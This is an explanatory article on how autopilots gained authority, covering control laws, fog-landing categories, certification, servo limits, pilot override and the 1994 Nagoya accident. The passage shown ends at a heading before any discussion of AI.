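# How autopilots gained authority, from gyroscopic stabilizers to automatic landing, and whether AI can follow the same path

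## What authority means in automatic flight control

An autopilot moves an aircraft's controls without a pilot's hands on them. The first autopilots did little more than hold an aeroplane level, but by the 1970s later ones were landing airliners in fog. Autopilots gained this authority over some sixty years, as regulators, airlines and pilots accepted each extension of it. Some people now ask whether artificial intelligence can earn trust the same way.

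An automatic system's authority is what it may command without a person acting, while its capability is what it is able to do. The two can differ widely. For example, an autopilot may be able to land in weather in which no airline has permission to use it.

### Axes, loops and servos

An ordinary twin-engined jet is flying from Madrid to London one evening, with fog forecast at Heathrow. The pilot can rotate the jet about three axes. The elevators, hinged surfaces on the tailplane, control pitch, which raises or lowers the nose. The ailerons, near the wingtips, control roll, which raises one wing and lowers the other. The rudder, on the fin, controls yaw, which swings the nose left or right. To turn, the pilot mostly uses roll, because the lift of a banked wing pulls the aircraft round.

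Automatic control of any axis works by feedback. A sensor measures what the aircraft is doing, a computer (in early equipment, an arrangement of gyroscopes, valves and levers) compares the measurement with the wanted value, and a motor moves a control surface so as to shrink the difference. Engineers call the rule that turns the difference into a control movement the control law. A simple one for holding a heading looks like this:

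commanded bank = A × (selected heading − measured heading)

aileron deflection = B × (commanded bank − measured bank) − C × rate of roll

Suppose A is 1, B is one half, and the jet over the Bay of Biscay is 10 degrees off its selected heading. The heading equation commands 10 degrees of bank. The wings are still level, so the aileron equation commands 5 degrees of aileron. As the jet banks, the bank error shrinks and the ailerons return towards neutral, while the roll-rate term opposes the roll and keeps the jet from overshooting the commanded bank. As the jet turns towards the selected heading, the commanded bank decreases and the wings return to level.

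The aileron equation is an inner loop, meaning fast feedback that damps a motion or holds an attitude. The heading equation is an outer loop, meaning slower feedback that holds a heading, height, path or speed by commanding the inner loop. When a pilot turns the heading knob, one number changes in the outer loop and the autopilot moves the ailerons. This layering helps explain how engineers could give autopilots new tasks without starting over each time. They could replace the heading knob with a radio beam and keep much of the inner loop.

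Some equipment, such as a yaw damper, has only an inner loop. Swept-wing jets tend to develop Dutch roll, a weaving motion in which the nose swings from side to side while the wings rock. A yaw damper senses the swing with a gyroscope and moves the rudder to counter it. It is a form of stability augmentation, automatic control that changes how the aircraft responds while the pilot keeps flying it.

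The motor that carries out the command is a servo, and its place in the linkage determines whether the pilot's controls move along with the control surface. In a series installation, the servo moves the surface without moving the pilot's controls. Yaw dampers on airliners usually work this way, so that the pedals don't twitch under the pilot's feet throughout the flight. In a parallel installation, the servo moves the surface and the pilot's controls together, so the crew can see the control wheel turn as the autopilot banks the jet.

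Servos and the electronics behind them can fail, and designers worried most about the hardover, a failure that drives a control as far as the servo can move it. The danger depends on how far that is. If a yaw damper can move the rudder only a few degrees, the crew can use the rest of the rudder's travel to counter a hardover. A hardover in a servo with the full travel of the elevator could break the aircraft or fly it into the ground. Designers therefore limited what servos could do, and regulators wanted pilots to be able to override a connected autopilot by force on the controls.

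### Four measures of authority

A servo limit describes how hard an automatic system can push. The system's authority depends just as much on which task it performs, in what conditions, and how long it acts before a person could step in. The yaw damper, the cruise autopilot and the automatic landing system on the London flight do not rank in the same order on all four measures.

The yaw damper has the least force of the three, since it can move the rudder only a few degrees. The cruise autopilot has stronger servos, which move the elevators and ailerons. The landing system needs at least as much control as the cruise autopilot because it must raise the nose firmly near the ground, even in gusts. On most airliners it also works with an automatic throttle.

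Ranking the systems by task gives the same order, but with larger gaps between them. The yaw damper suppresses one oscillation, regardless of where the jet is going. The cruise autopilot holds the height and follows the route that the crew selected. An automatic landing system has to take the aircraft down to the runway, perform the flare (the manoeuvre that reduces the rate of descent just before touchdown), and put the wheels down on a particular stretch of the runway.

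The order reverses when the systems are ranked by the range of conditions in which crews can use them. Crews leave the yaw damper on from before takeoff until after landing, in nearly any weather. They use the cruise autopilot for most of the flight, in cloud or clear air. They may use the landing system in thick fog only at a runway with suitable radio beams and lighting, within wind limits, with a crew trained for it, and with other traffic held clear of the beams. On a Boeing 747-400, the limits for an automatic landing are 25 knots of crosswind and 10 knots of tailwind.

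The time a pilot has to intervene differs widely among the three systems. The yaw damper finishes each correction before a pilot could judge whether it was right. The cruise autopilot may run untouched for hours, but the crew could take over at almost any moment, several miles above the ground. During an automatic landing, the time available decreases steadily. An airliner descending a three-degree path at 140 knots loses about 12 feet a second, so it is about 16 seconds from the runway at 200 feet, 8 seconds at 100 feet and 4 seconds at 50 feet (the flare lengthens the last figure slightly).

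"More authority" is vague unless the measure is specified. Engineers and regulators often increased a system's authority by one measure while limiting it by another. They let the yaw damper act faster than any pilot because it could move the rudder only slightly, and they let the landing system act in the last four seconds because its use was limited to narrow conditions.

### Landing when the pilot cannot see the runway

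The instrument landing system (ILS) is a set of radio beams that mark the runway centreline and the descent path. One transmitter, the localizer, stands beyond the far end of the runway and sends out two overlapping signals. A receiver in the aircraft picks them up at equal strength only on the centreline. A second transmitter, beside the runway, uses the same method to mark a descent path of about three degrees. An autopilot can treat the distance from either beam as an error and steer to remove it.

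The beams spread out from their transmitters, so one degree off the localizer is a much smaller distance close in than ten miles out, and the control law has to allow for that. Metal also reflects the beams, so parked aircraft and vehicles near the antennas can change the signal that a landing aircraft receives. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore requires airports to keep them out of a critical area around the antennas. The descent beam is no use for the flare, so the landing system relies on a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing a signal off the ground.

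Two numbers limit how far a crew may follow the beams. The decision height is the height at which they must abandon the approach and climb away (a go-around or missed approach) unless they have the required view of the lights or the runway. Runway visual range (RVR) is the distance over which a pilot on the centreline can see the runway's markings or lights, according to *Annex I Definitions for terms used in Annexes II to VIII*, published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Instruments beside the runway measure RVR, but they sample only a short stretch of air, and visibility from the cockpit can be better or worse than the reported figure, particularly in patchy fog.

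Regulators sort approaches into categories by these two numbers. The table below uses the limits defined by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that sets common standards. They come from the FAA's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations (AWO)* (2018), which also gives the American definitions.

| Category | Decision height | Runway visual range |
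|---|---|---|
| I | 200 ft (60 m) or higher | 1,800 ft (550 m) or more |
| II | below 200 ft, not below 100 ft (30 m) | 1,000 ft (300 m) or more |
| IIIa | below 100 ft, or none | 600 ft (175 m) or more |
| IIIb | below 50 ft (15 m), or none | below 600 ft, not below 200 ft (50 m) |
| IIIc | none | no limit |

These figures have changed, and the labels are going out of use. The American definition of Category II starts at 150 feet instead of 200. When the FAA wrote its first criteria for Category IIIa in 1969, the lowest permitted visual range was 700 feet. The FAA's *Removal of Category IIIa, IIIb, and IIIc Definitions* (2012) took the three subcategories out of the agency's regulations because neither aircraft certification nor operational approval still used them. European guidance has also stopped subdividing Category III, according to the training firm Sassofia (2023). The old letters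 still appear in most histories and in the dates that follow.

At 200 feet on a three-degree path, the London flight is about 3,800 feet short of the point where the path meets the runway. With a visual range of 1,800 feet, the pilot can see approach lights but not the touchdown point, and has a quarter of a minute to line up by eye and land. At 50 feet, with a visual range of 600 feet, the pilot sees a few lights and has four seconds. The FAA says this view is "not sufficient for an unguided, visual landing" and allows the pilot only to verify that the aircraft is in position to land, so the pilot still has the authority to reject the landing but can't see well enough to fly it by eye.

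With some equipment, the pilot doesn't even need to make the visual check. The FAA generally lets crews land without a decision height if the system can still complete the landing after a single failure (a fail-operational system) and can also guide the aircraft along the runway. If a failure would instead make the system disconnect without upsetting the flight path (a fail-passive system), the FAA requires a decision height, typically 50 feet or more. In both cases, it expects an automatic landing to need no pilot intervention but still requires a way for the pilot to intervene.

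### Certifying the aircraft, approving the airline

Permission to land in fog comes in two parts. One is type certification, a regulator's finding that a design meets the safety rules. The manufacturer normally demonstrates the landing equipment once, by analysis and test, and the finding then covers every aircraft built to that design. The approved flight manual records the equipment's demonstrated capabilities.

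Operational approval goes to the airline. In the United States, operations specifications set the lowest visibility in which that airline may land. The FAA considers crew training, maintenance and the airports as well as the aircraft. The most restrictive of the aircraft, the crew and the runway's approach system sets the limit. A crew authorized to land with a visual range of 300 feet needs 600 feet if either the aircraft or the runway's equipment can be used only down to 600. Some aircraft may use their Category III authority only at certain runways, because sloping ground or an uneven guidance beam disrupts their landings elsewhere.

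For at least a year after the FAA authorizes the lower limits, the airline must also submit a monthly count of satisfactory and unsatisfactory approaches, with reasons for the unsatisfactory ones. It must report as soon as possible any failure that made the crew intervene below 100 feet in weather worse than Category I. A type certificate alone doesn't provide this evidence, because it is based on what the manufacturer could show before the airline began flying.

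The argument over the 2012 rule illustrates the division of labour. Boeing warned that deleting the definitions without further guidance would cause confusion about what each operator could do. Two anonymous commenters feared that crews with fail-passive equipment would fly to the limits meant for fail-operational equipment. The FAA replied that the airline's operations specifications, not the definitions, set those limits, and that the specifications were not changing.

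Even a certified aircraft can be capable of more than its operator is authorized to do with it. The FAA noted in 2012 that a manufacturer may demonstrate an automatic landing and rollout at a visual range of 150 feet, and that the flight manual will include this. In 2018, the lowest limit the FAA would authorize for any American operator was still 300 feet, because crews needed about that much visibility to turn off the runway and taxi safely by eye. The FAA had never authorized Category IIIc, which is landing with no visibility limit, because it had never written criteria for it.

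### The main steps by date

The entries on ICAO and on American rules follow the FAA's own account of 2012.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1914 | Lawrence Sperry demonstrates a gyroscopic stabilizer near Paris with his hands off the controls |
| 1937 | A US Army aircraft makes a fully automatic landing in Ohio |
| 1947 | A US Air Force transport crosses the Atlantic on autopilot, takeoff and landing included |
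| Late 1940s | Boeing fits a yaw damper to the B-47, a swept-wing jet bomber |
| 1965 | A British European Airways Trident touches down automatically with passengers aboard |
| 1966–67 | ICAO defines Category III, then IIIa, IIIb and IIIc |
| 1968 | The French Caravelle becomes the first airliner certified for Category III |
| 1969 | The FAA issues its first Category IIIa criteria |
| 1971 | The FAA certifies the first US aircraft for Category IIIa |
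| 1972 | The Trident gains Category IIIa certification |
| 1975 | The Trident gains Category IIIb certification |
| 1984 | The FAA issues its first Category IIIb criteria, for a visual range of 600 feet |

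## Gyroscopic stabilizers and early autopilots, 1891 to 1945

*Automatic flight controls in fixed wing aircraft* (Howard, 1973) traced the first efforts at automatic control to 1873, thirty years before the Wright brothers' first powered flight. In 1891 Hiram Maxim, known for his machine gun, applied for a British patent on a flying machine with a gyroscopic stabilizer. A gyroscope is a spinning wheel that keeps pointing the same way when the vehicle tilts, provided its mounting lets it turn freely. In Maxim's design, the tilt would open a valve and let steam into a cylinder, which would move the elevators and bring the nose back. He never found out whether this worked in the air, because his steam-powered aeroplane never flew freely. In Kent in 1894, it ran along rails, lifted for a moment and broke a guard rail.

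Most early builders hoped that the shape of the aeroplane would keep it steady. A tail well behind the wings tends to bring the nose back after a gust, and wings that slope upwards towards the tips tend to level themselves. Wilbur and Orville Wright instead accepted an aeroplane that didn't right itself, and gave the pilot a movable elevator and wings that twisted to control it. The pilot had to keep correcting it, as a cyclist does, and could not let go for long.

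Orville Wright then tried to automate the corrections. His stabilizer used pendulums to detect tilt and was powered by a wind-driven generator. On 31 December 1913, near Dayton, Ohio, he flew seven circuits of a field with his hands above his head. The Spectator (1914) reported that he claimed the device would make aeroplanes "absolutely fool-proof" and hoped it would come into general use within months.

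A pendulum, however, responds to acceleration the same way it responds to tilt. If an aeroplane gains speed at a tenth of the acceleration of gravity, a pendulum swings back by nearly 6 degrees, as if the nose had risen. In a correctly banked turn, it lines up with the aeroplane's floor-to-ceiling axis and registers no bank. A gyroscope avoids most of these errors, and within six months a rival had flown one in public.

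### The Sperry stabilizer

Elmer Sperry was an American inventor who made gyrocompasses for warships. He had also built ship stabilizers, in which a large gyroscope directly resisted rolling. For the aeroplane, according to *Elmer Ambrose Sperry* (Hunsaker, 1954), he instead built a gyroscopic unit that kept only itself level, and used it to switch on motors that moved the ailerons and elevators, while his son Lawrence did the flying.

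Elmer Sperry described the mechanism in *Aeroplane-stabilizer*, a patent he applied for in July 1914. Four electrically driven gyroscopes held a small platform level. When a gust dropped one wing, the aeroplane tilted around the platform, and a contact fixed to the aeroplane moved against a contact on the platform. This closed a circuit to an electromagnet, which engaged one of two clutches. A small windmill in the airstream kept these clutches spinning in opposite directions. The engaged clutch turned a drum, and cords from the drum moved the ailerons. Another pair of clutches drove the elevators in the same way.

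A simple switch would have driven the ailerons to their limit at the slightest tilt. To prevent this, Sperry ran a second set of cords from the drum back to the contacts. As the ailerons moved, these cords shifted the contact until the circuit opened and the ailerons stopped. This mechanism, which engineers call a follow-up, made the size of the correction depend on the size of the tilt and removed the correction as the wings came level.

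Friction and small forces make a gyroscope drift, so the platform also needed a way to return to level. Sperry hung it with its weight slightly below the pivots so gravity would gradually pull it back. This brought back some of the pendulum's weakness, and he noted that long spiral descents were especially troublesome. He added a small motor to push the platform upright when the gyroscopes had swung too far.

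Sperry's patent specifies electric clutches and a windmill, with compressed air as an alternative, although later accounts often describe the 1914 device as hydraulic. Hunsaker, writing forty years later, also described clutches, but a picture caption in *Aeroplane stabilizer* (1916) refers to an "air motor" mounted beneath the radiator. Later accounts also often credit the device with holding a heading and a height. In the patent, the pilot steered with the rudder, and a linkage from the rudder changed the bank that the stabilizer held in a turn. The patent includes a barometer to increase the angle of the wings above a certain altitude, where the air is thinner, but Sperry described no means of returning the aeroplane to a chosen height.

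Lawrence Sperry demonstrated the device on 18 June 1914 at an aeroplane safety competition on the Seine near Paris. Of the 57 specially equipped aircraft, only his had a gyroscopic stabilizer, according to Military Times' *Lawrence Sperry*. He flew low past the judges with his hands in the air while his mechanic, Emil Cachin, climbed out onto a wing. On the last pass, Sperry went out onto the other wing and left his seat empty. Hunsaker wrote that Sperry won the 50,000-franc prize.

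The wing-walking showed the judges that the stabilizer had enough force to keep the airplane level with a man on the wing. A 150-pound man standing seven feet out applies a rolling moment of about 1,000 pound-feet, and unlike a gust, he applies it continuously. But the judges saw only a few passes on a sunny day, so they learned almost nothing about how often the device would fail.

### Little demand, except for aircraft without pilots

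The First World War began within weeks, and military pilots didn't want a stabilizer. Hunsaker explained that they needed to maneuver sharply to escape or attack, and stabilization wouldn't help them do that. Duane McRuer and Dunstan Graham, engineers who wrote about the history of flight control, judged that aircraft designers of the time had no use for the invention either. Shipowners had also disliked the weight, cost and upkeep of Sperry's ship stabilizers, even though the devices reduced rolling.

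The Sperrys kept simplifying the equipment. *Mechanical pilot for aeroplanes*, a patent Lawrence Sperry applied for in 1916, replaced the four gyroscopes with one that spun on a vertical axis, with electrical contacts for each direction of tilt.

The US Navy, meanwhile, wanted automatic control for a flying bomb. Besides the stabilizer, the bomb's equipment included a gyroscope for heading and a barometer for height, which may be why some writers credit the 1914 device with both functions. In trials in 1917, a seaplane with a safety pilot aboard flew 30 miles on automatic control and dropped a sandbag within two miles of its target. Flights without a pilot went worse, and several aircraft crashed soon after launch. On 17 October 1918 a pilotless seaplane kept within 2 degrees of its intended course, but it flew past its planned eight miles because the gear for ending the flight failed. Observers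 last saw it heading east at about 4,000 feet, and nobody found it.

British autopilots developed in a similar way. The Royal Navy paid for research into pilotless aircraft because it wanted targets for its anti-aircraft gunners, and the Royal Aircraft Establishment flew a successful one in 1925. The British autopilot of the 1930s came from that research.

### Fog, fatigue and the airlines

Peacetime flying gave pilots reasons to want the help. Mail and passenger services had to keep to timetables, flights grew longer, and pilots met more cloud. A pilot who can't see the horizon soon loses track of which way is up. The magnetic compass made things worse, because when it tilted in a turn it could show a turn in the wrong direction. Hunsaker described pilots caught in fog who spiralled into the ground.

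Elmer Sperry's turn indicator of 1917 showed the pilot whether the aircraft was turning. He later added a directional gyro, which showed heading, and a gyro horizon, which showed pitch and bank. In September 1929 James Doolittle used these instruments and radio beams to take off, fly and land without seeing outside the cockpit.

Instrument flying also made autopilots easier to design. Haus (1936) argued in *Automatic Stabilization* that if a pilot could fly by instruments alone, it should be possible to state exactly which control movement each instrument reading required. Building a machine to make those movements would then be, in his words, "a relatively simple matter".

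Haus also explained why a well-shaped airframe couldn't do the same job. After a gust, a stable aeroplane may return to level flight, but no aerodynamic force turns it back to its old heading. Some builders had enlarged the tail fin to make their aeroplanes fly straighter, but this had the opposite effect. If the fin is too powerful relative to the wings' tendency to level themselves, a small bank grows into a spiral. Someone therefore had to steer for the whole flight.

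*Aeronautics: Gyroscopic Stabilizer*, in Time magazine, described a Sperry device that controlled a Ford trimotor airliner through wind and fog, while the pilot scarcely touched the controls except to take off and land. This version had two gyroscopes and worked the rudder as well as the ailerons and elevators, so it could hold a heading.

American airlines began ordering Sperry autopilots in the early 1930s. The A-2, Sperry's model of that period, used the same two gyroscopes as the pilot's directional gyro and gyro horizon. Jets of air sensed how far the aircraft had moved from the chosen attitude, and pistons driven by oil pressure moved the controls. By 1935, an automatic stabilizer was usual equipment on some American transports.

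Wiley Post's solo flight round the world in July 1933 gave the A-2 its best publicity. He flew with the autopilot and a radio direction finder in place of a navigator, and finished about 21 hours faster than the 8 days, 15 hours and 51 minutes he had taken with Harold Gatty in 1931. He napped while the autopilot flew, reportedly holding a wrench tied to his finger so that it would drop and jerk him awake if he fell too deeply asleep. The flight showed that an autopilot could relieve a tired pilot, but hardly that the A-2 was reliable, since he had trouble with it on the way.

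Airlines and pilots accepted autopilots on the evidence of demonstrations and flight tests like these, with little theory behind it. Haus complained that most work on automatic piloting was confidential. In 1938 the US government's aeronautical research agency published *Longitudinal stability in relation to the use of an automatic pilot*, which worked through the equations for two small aircraft, but by then airlines had been using autopilots for years. Thin evidence was tolerable because the autopilot's mistakes were easy to correct. A US Army aircraft landed itself in 1937, but airline crews used their autopilots in cruise, with height to spare and a pilot at the controls.

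### The displacement law

Most of these autopilots used some version of one control law:

control movement = gearing × attitude error

This resembles the aileron equation for the jet over the Bay of Biscay, without the term for rate of roll. The gearing, B in that equation, is the number of degrees the control moves for each degree of error. Engineers call this a displacement law because the correction depends only on how far the aircraft is from the chosen attitude.

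The C-1, a wartime autopilot from Minneapolis-Honeywell, had a gearing of about one. If a gust left a bomber's left wing 4 degrees low, the autopilot applied 4 degrees of aileron. It reduced the aileron to 2 degrees when the wing had come halfway up, and to zero when the bomber was level.

This law cannot fully correct a steady disturbance. Suppose an engine fails and the bomber needs 3 degrees of aileron to stop it rolling. With a gearing of one, the autopilot applies 3 degrees only when the error is 3 degrees, so the bomber settles with one wing 3 degrees low. Cachin's weight on the wing in 1914 would have had the same effect. Doubling the gearing halves the error to 1.5 degrees.

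Higher gearing creates a different problem if the servo is slow. If the ailerons lag half a second behind the gyroscope while the low wing rises at 4 degrees a second, they are still set for an error of 2 degrees when the wing reaches level, and they push it past level. They are 2 degrees out of place with a gearing of one and 4 degrees with a gearing of two. The aircraft's natural resistance to rolling absorbs some of the excess, but if the gearing is too high, the wings rock from side to side.

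Ship designers had already met this problem. Early automatic steering that responded only to heading error failed, according to lecture slides from LTH, the engineering faculty at Lund University. In 1913, James Henderson fixed this by adding a gyroscope that measured how fast the ship was turning, so the rudder could start to counter the turn before the ship reached its course. The Sperry A-3 aircraft autopilot, fitted to early B-17 bombers, reacted slowly and tended to overcorrect in rough air. Its successor, the A-5, also took account of how quickly the error was changing.

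### Steering from the bombardier's seat

The A-5 and the C-1 belonged to a new generation that carried signals electrically. The A-5 had a vacuum-tube amplifier for each axis, but its servos still used oil pressure to move the controls. The C-1 moved them with electric motors. Pilots could adjust the C-1's gearing in flight with knobs marked "ratio", turning them down if the aircraft began to rock and up if it responded sluggishly.

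Electrical signals were also easy to combine, so other equipment could steer the aircraft through the autopilot. The US Army Air Forces used this for bombing, which required steadier flying than most pilots could manage by hand. A bomb dropped from 20,000 feet at 250 miles an hour takes about 35 seconds to fall and travels nearly 13,000 feet forward, ignoring air resistance. If the aircraft's path is one degree off at release, the bomb lands more than 200 feet to one side.

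Before the C-1 autopilot, the bombardier's sight moved a needle on the pilot's instrument panel, and the pilot steered to keep the needle centred. With the C-1, the bombardier could steer directly. Looking through the telescope of a Norden bombsight, he turned its knobs to keep the crosshairs on the target. Turning the course knobs also sent a heading error to the autopilot, which banked the bomber until it was on the new course. The sight calculated when to release the bombs.

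The bombardier was now part of the outer loop, supplying the heading as the heading knob does on a later airliner, while the inner loop worked as before. The pilot gave up steering for the few minutes of the bombing run but still had to hold height and airspeed constant, because the sight's calculation depended on them and the C-1 controlled neither. He could also switch off the autopilot and take back control of the bomber.

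## Limits on autopilot servos and the pilot's power to override

A pilot who switched off the C-1 autopilot at 20,000 feet usually had time to correct whatever it had done to the bomber. Designers couldn't promise that gyroscopes, amplifiers and motors would never fail, and early autopilots had no duplicate equipment to take over if they did. The pilot was the only backup, so designers limited the servos to keep the autopilot from doing serious harm before the pilot reacted, and to leave the pilot enough strength, time and height to take over.

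### Force limits, clutches, buttons and stops

The most basic limit is on force. If an elevator servo can apply the equivalent of at most 30 pounds at the control column, a pilot who pulls with 50 pounds will override it. On aircraft whose cables run straight to the control surfaces, a force limit also helps protect the structure. The air load on a deflected surface grows with the square of the airspeed, so a servo that can hold the elevator at 8 degrees at 150 knots can hold it at only about 2 degrees at 300 knots. Each degree has about four times the effect at the higher speed, so the servo's maximum effect on the aircraft stays roughly constant. When hydraulic actuators move the surfaces, a force limit no longer provides this protection, because the servo moves only a valve and doesn't push against the air load.

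A slip clutch between the servo and the cables slips once the force across it passes a set value. It protects against a seized motor or gearbox, which could otherwise lock the elevator in place even with the power off. Clutches and limiters appear in many of the autopilot diagrams that Johnston (1975) collected in *Flight Control Systems Properties and Problems, Volume II*. The set value needs to be high enough for the autopilot to hold the controls in rough air, but low enough for the pilot to overpower the clutch. Cable friction and manufacturing tolerances shift the actual limit, and the FAA's advisory circular *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) asks manufacturers to consider how this variation affects the autopilot's performance.

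The quick-disconnect button takes the autopilot off the controls altogether. The FAA requires one on each pilot's control wheel, and wants pilots to be able to find it without looking and press it without shifting their grip. The button lets the pilot stop a runaway servo without fighting it, but only once the pilot notices the failure. The button can fail too, so manufacturers have to assess what happens if the autopilot stays connected. If they need to provide a second way to disconnect it, the FAA doesn't accept pulling a circuit breaker.

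Stops limit how far a servo can move a control surface, even when nobody has noticed a failure. Designers use them on yaw dampers.

Servo limits and pilot override work best against sudden, obvious failures. But a fault can also bank the aircraft too slowly for the crew to feel, while the servo stays well within its limits. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, asked the FAA for guidance on such failures, according to the FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2004), a proposal to rewrite the autopilot rule.

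A working autopilot can also hide a problem from the pilot. If ice builds up on one wing, the autopilot keeps the wings level by applying more and more aileron until it reaches its limit. If it then disconnects, the aircraft rolls and may surprise the pilot. The FAA now wants crews to get an alert first, a principle it calls "bark before bite".

### The rule before 2006

The American rule on autopilots, section 25.1329, began as a paragraph in part 4b of the Civil Air Regulations, which governed airliner design until the FAA recodified the regulations in the 1960s. The FAA amended the section in October 1978 and, according to the history printed with *FAR Part 25 Sec. 25.1329* (2006), did not amend it again until 2006.

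Under the 1978 text, pilots had to be able to disconnect the autopilot "quickly and positively", using release controls on both pilots' control wheels. The autopilot had to be incapable of producing hazardous loads on the aircraft or hazardous deviations from its flight path, both in normal operation and after a malfunction, "assuming that corrective action begins within a reasonable period of time". The European rule was almost identical, but also required a warning when the autopilot disconnected. Neither rule mentioned overriding the autopilot while it was engaged.

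The phrase about corrective action meant that the safety argument relied partly on the pilot's reaction. A failure that would eventually break the aircraft was acceptable if a pilot would correct it in time.

### Reaction time and minimum height

Testing a design against a "reasonable period" requires a number. The FAA's 2014 circular splits the delay into recognition and reaction. For a hardover, the FAA normally wants manufacturers to allow at least one second for the pilot to recognize the failure from the aircraft's motion, the instruments or an alert. Movement of the control wheel alone doesn't count as a cue.

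The test pilot then waits three seconds before starting the recovery in climb, cruise and descent, and one second on an approach, where the FAA assumes the pilot is watching closely. Below about 80 feet, the FAA allows no wait after recognition. The recovery shouldn't add more than about half the acceleration of gravity (0.5 g).

A hypothetical example shows how much these seconds matter. Suppose a failure pushes the nose down and accelerates the aircraft downward at 0.5 g, so that its rate of descent increases by about 16 feet per second every second. The pilot does nothing for 3 seconds, then pulls up with an equal 0.5 g until the extra rate of descent is gone.

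height lost = (½ × 16.1 × 3²) + (½ × 16.1 × 3²) ≈ 145 feet

The first term is the height lost before the pilot acts, and the second is the height lost during the recovery. Both count only the loss beyond the intended path. If the pilot acts after 1 second, each term is about 8 feet, for a total of about 16 feet. The loss grows with the square of the delay, so tripling the delay multiplies the loss by nine.

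The 3 seconds in this example do not include the time the pilot takes to recognize the failure. The table adds the FAA's minimum of one second for recognition, with the same 0.5 g failure and recovery.

| Phase of flight | Recognition + reaction | Height lost beyond the intended path |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 80 ft | 1 + 0 seconds | 16 ft |
| Approach | 1 + 1 seconds | 64 ft |
| Cruise | 1 + 3 seconds | 258 ft |

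Losing 258 feet in cruise may injure people who aren't wearing seat belts, but the aircraft has plenty of height left. The FAA therefore sets no general limit on autopilot use in cruise. On an approach, the height lost determines what the FAA calls the minimum use height, the lowest height at which the crew may leave the autopilot connected.

Some approaches have no descent beam or other vertical path for the crew to follow. On these approaches, the minimum use height for an autopilot that isn't fail-passive is typically twice the height loss or 50 feet, whichever is greater. A height loss of 64 feet would give a minimum of about 130 feet.

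On an ILS approach, the manufacturer plots the worst deviation below a three-degree path and checks that it stays above an imaginary surface that rises 1 foot in every 29. The surface is less steep than the path, so the gap between them narrows towards the runway. Below some height, the gap is too small for the deviation, so the pilot must disconnect the autopilot before descending that far.

Airlines must also observe the minimum heights for autopilot use set in the operating rules. The FAA revised these in *Minimum Altitudes for Use of Autopilots* so that airlines could use more advanced autopilots while still flying with older ones.

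The least certain part of all these calculations is how quickly the pilot reacts. A test pilot knows that a failure is coming and counts out the delay before responding, but an airline pilot several hours into a flight isn't expecting one and could take longer. The FAA wrote in a 2004 proposal that earlier assumptions about how well crews monitored the aircraft on autopilot were out of date, partly because crews had come to rely on automation much more. Yet it used the same reaction times, three seconds and one second, in both that proposal and the 2014 circular.

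### Why a weak servo lands badly

A designer can reduce the height loss by weakening the servo. If a failure can add only 0.1 g instead of 0.5 g, the aircraft loses about 8 feet instead of 64 during a two-second delay and a 0.5 g recovery.

But the same limit applies when the autopilot is working correctly. Suppose a gust leaves the jet from Madrid sinking at 22 feet a second at a height of 50 feet, 10 feet a second faster than normal. The landing system has to slow the descent to about 2 feet a second before touchdown. With 0.5 g available, this takes about 1.2 seconds and 15 feet. With 0.1 g it would take about 6 seconds and 75 feet, so the jet would hit the ground before it had slowed enough.

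A servo weak enough to be harmless at 50 feet may be too weak to land the aircraft in a gust. McRuer and Johnston (1975), in *Flight Control Systems Properties and Problems, Volume I*, described a similar trade-off in command augmentation systems, which reshape the pilot's commands before they reach the control surfaces. They wrote that these systems, which generally have large authority, "can deliver more performance and, conversely, suffer greater problem potential".

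### Nagoya, 1994

Override also depends on the pilot's force reaching everything the autopilot moves, which it didn't on a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 approaching Nagoya, Japan, on 26 April 1994.

On an airliner like the A300, the elevators make quick changes in pitch. The horizontal stabilizer pivots slowly to trim the aircraft, so that neither the pilot nor the autopilot has to hold the elevators deflected for long. At Nagoya the autopilot was in go-around mode, which commands a climb, but the crew pushed the control column forward to continue the descent. This moved the elevators to lower the nose, while the autopilot moved the stabilizer to raise it.

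The crew could overpower the autopilot at the elevators, but pushing on the column didn't stop the motor that moved the stabilizer, so the aircraft went further out of trim the longer they pushed. According to the FAA's summary, the out-of-trim condition, high engine thrust, and flaps retracted too far together caused a stall. The accident killed 264 people.

The FAA compares two surfaces opposing each other in this way to a jackknife. The aircraft may seem under control while the pilot keeps pushing, but it can pitch violently if the pilot lets go or the autopilot disconnects.

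Nagoya was the worst of several accidents and incidents in which pilots fought a connected autopilot. On 13 July 1996, the captain of an American Airlines MD-11 near Westerly, Rhode Island, worried that the autopilot wouldn't level off at 24,000 feet. He began pulling back on the column and then disconnected the autopilot. With the autopilot no longer opposing his pull, the aircraft pitched up sharply, reaching 2.3 g. Four people were injured. The NTSB later urged the FAA to require new autopilots to prevent upsets when pilots moved the controls.

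AINonline's *autopilot safety fears prompt airworthiness rewrite* (2006) also linked the new rule to the fatal upset of a Greek government Falcon 900B in September 1999. The pilot had pulled back on the control column after a failure in the system that gives the pitch controls their feel.

### How the override rule changed

Designers had assumed that pilots would always disconnect the autopilot before moving the controls. After the 1994 Nagoya accident, the FAA set up a team to study how crews worked with cockpit automation, which reported in June 1996. The FAA proposed a new autopilot rule in August 2004 and published the final version, *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems*, on 11 April 2006. It took effect a month later.

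Under the current rule, published in the eCFR as *Flight guidance system*, the autopilot "may not create a potential hazard when the flightcrew applies an override force". The older limits on hazardous loads and flight-path deviations remain, as does the assumption that the pilot acts within a reasonable time. EASA proposed a matching European rule in *NPA No 18-2006* (2006), which also traced the change to Nagoya.

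The FAA decided not to forbid pilots from overriding the autopilot, because force on the controls might be a crew's last resort after a failure or their quickest way to avoid another aircraft. One member of the group drafting the rule objected when the FAA called override a "normal condition", fearing that people would take it for an ordinary way to disconnect. The FAA changed the wording to "normal event" but still classified override as normal, because the rule allows bigger disturbances in abnormal conditions. The rule now allows only a minor disturbance when an override disconnects the autopilot in normal conditions.

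In one of the two kinds of design the circular covers, the autopilot disconnects when the pilot applies significant force. The FAA has found 25 pounds suitable on some aircraft outside the approach, and it has accepted higher forces near the ground to prevent accidental disconnections. When the pilot applies less than the disconnect force, the automatic trim must not create a hazard by working against the pilot, as it did at Nagoya.

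In the other kind of design, the autopilot stays connected however hard the pilot pushes on the controls. The manufacturer has to show that the aircraft remains safe during a long override and when the pilot suddenly lets go. The 2006 rule applies to new designs and significant changes to existing ones, so it didn't by itself require airlines to modify aircraft already in service.

### Why override is not enough in fog

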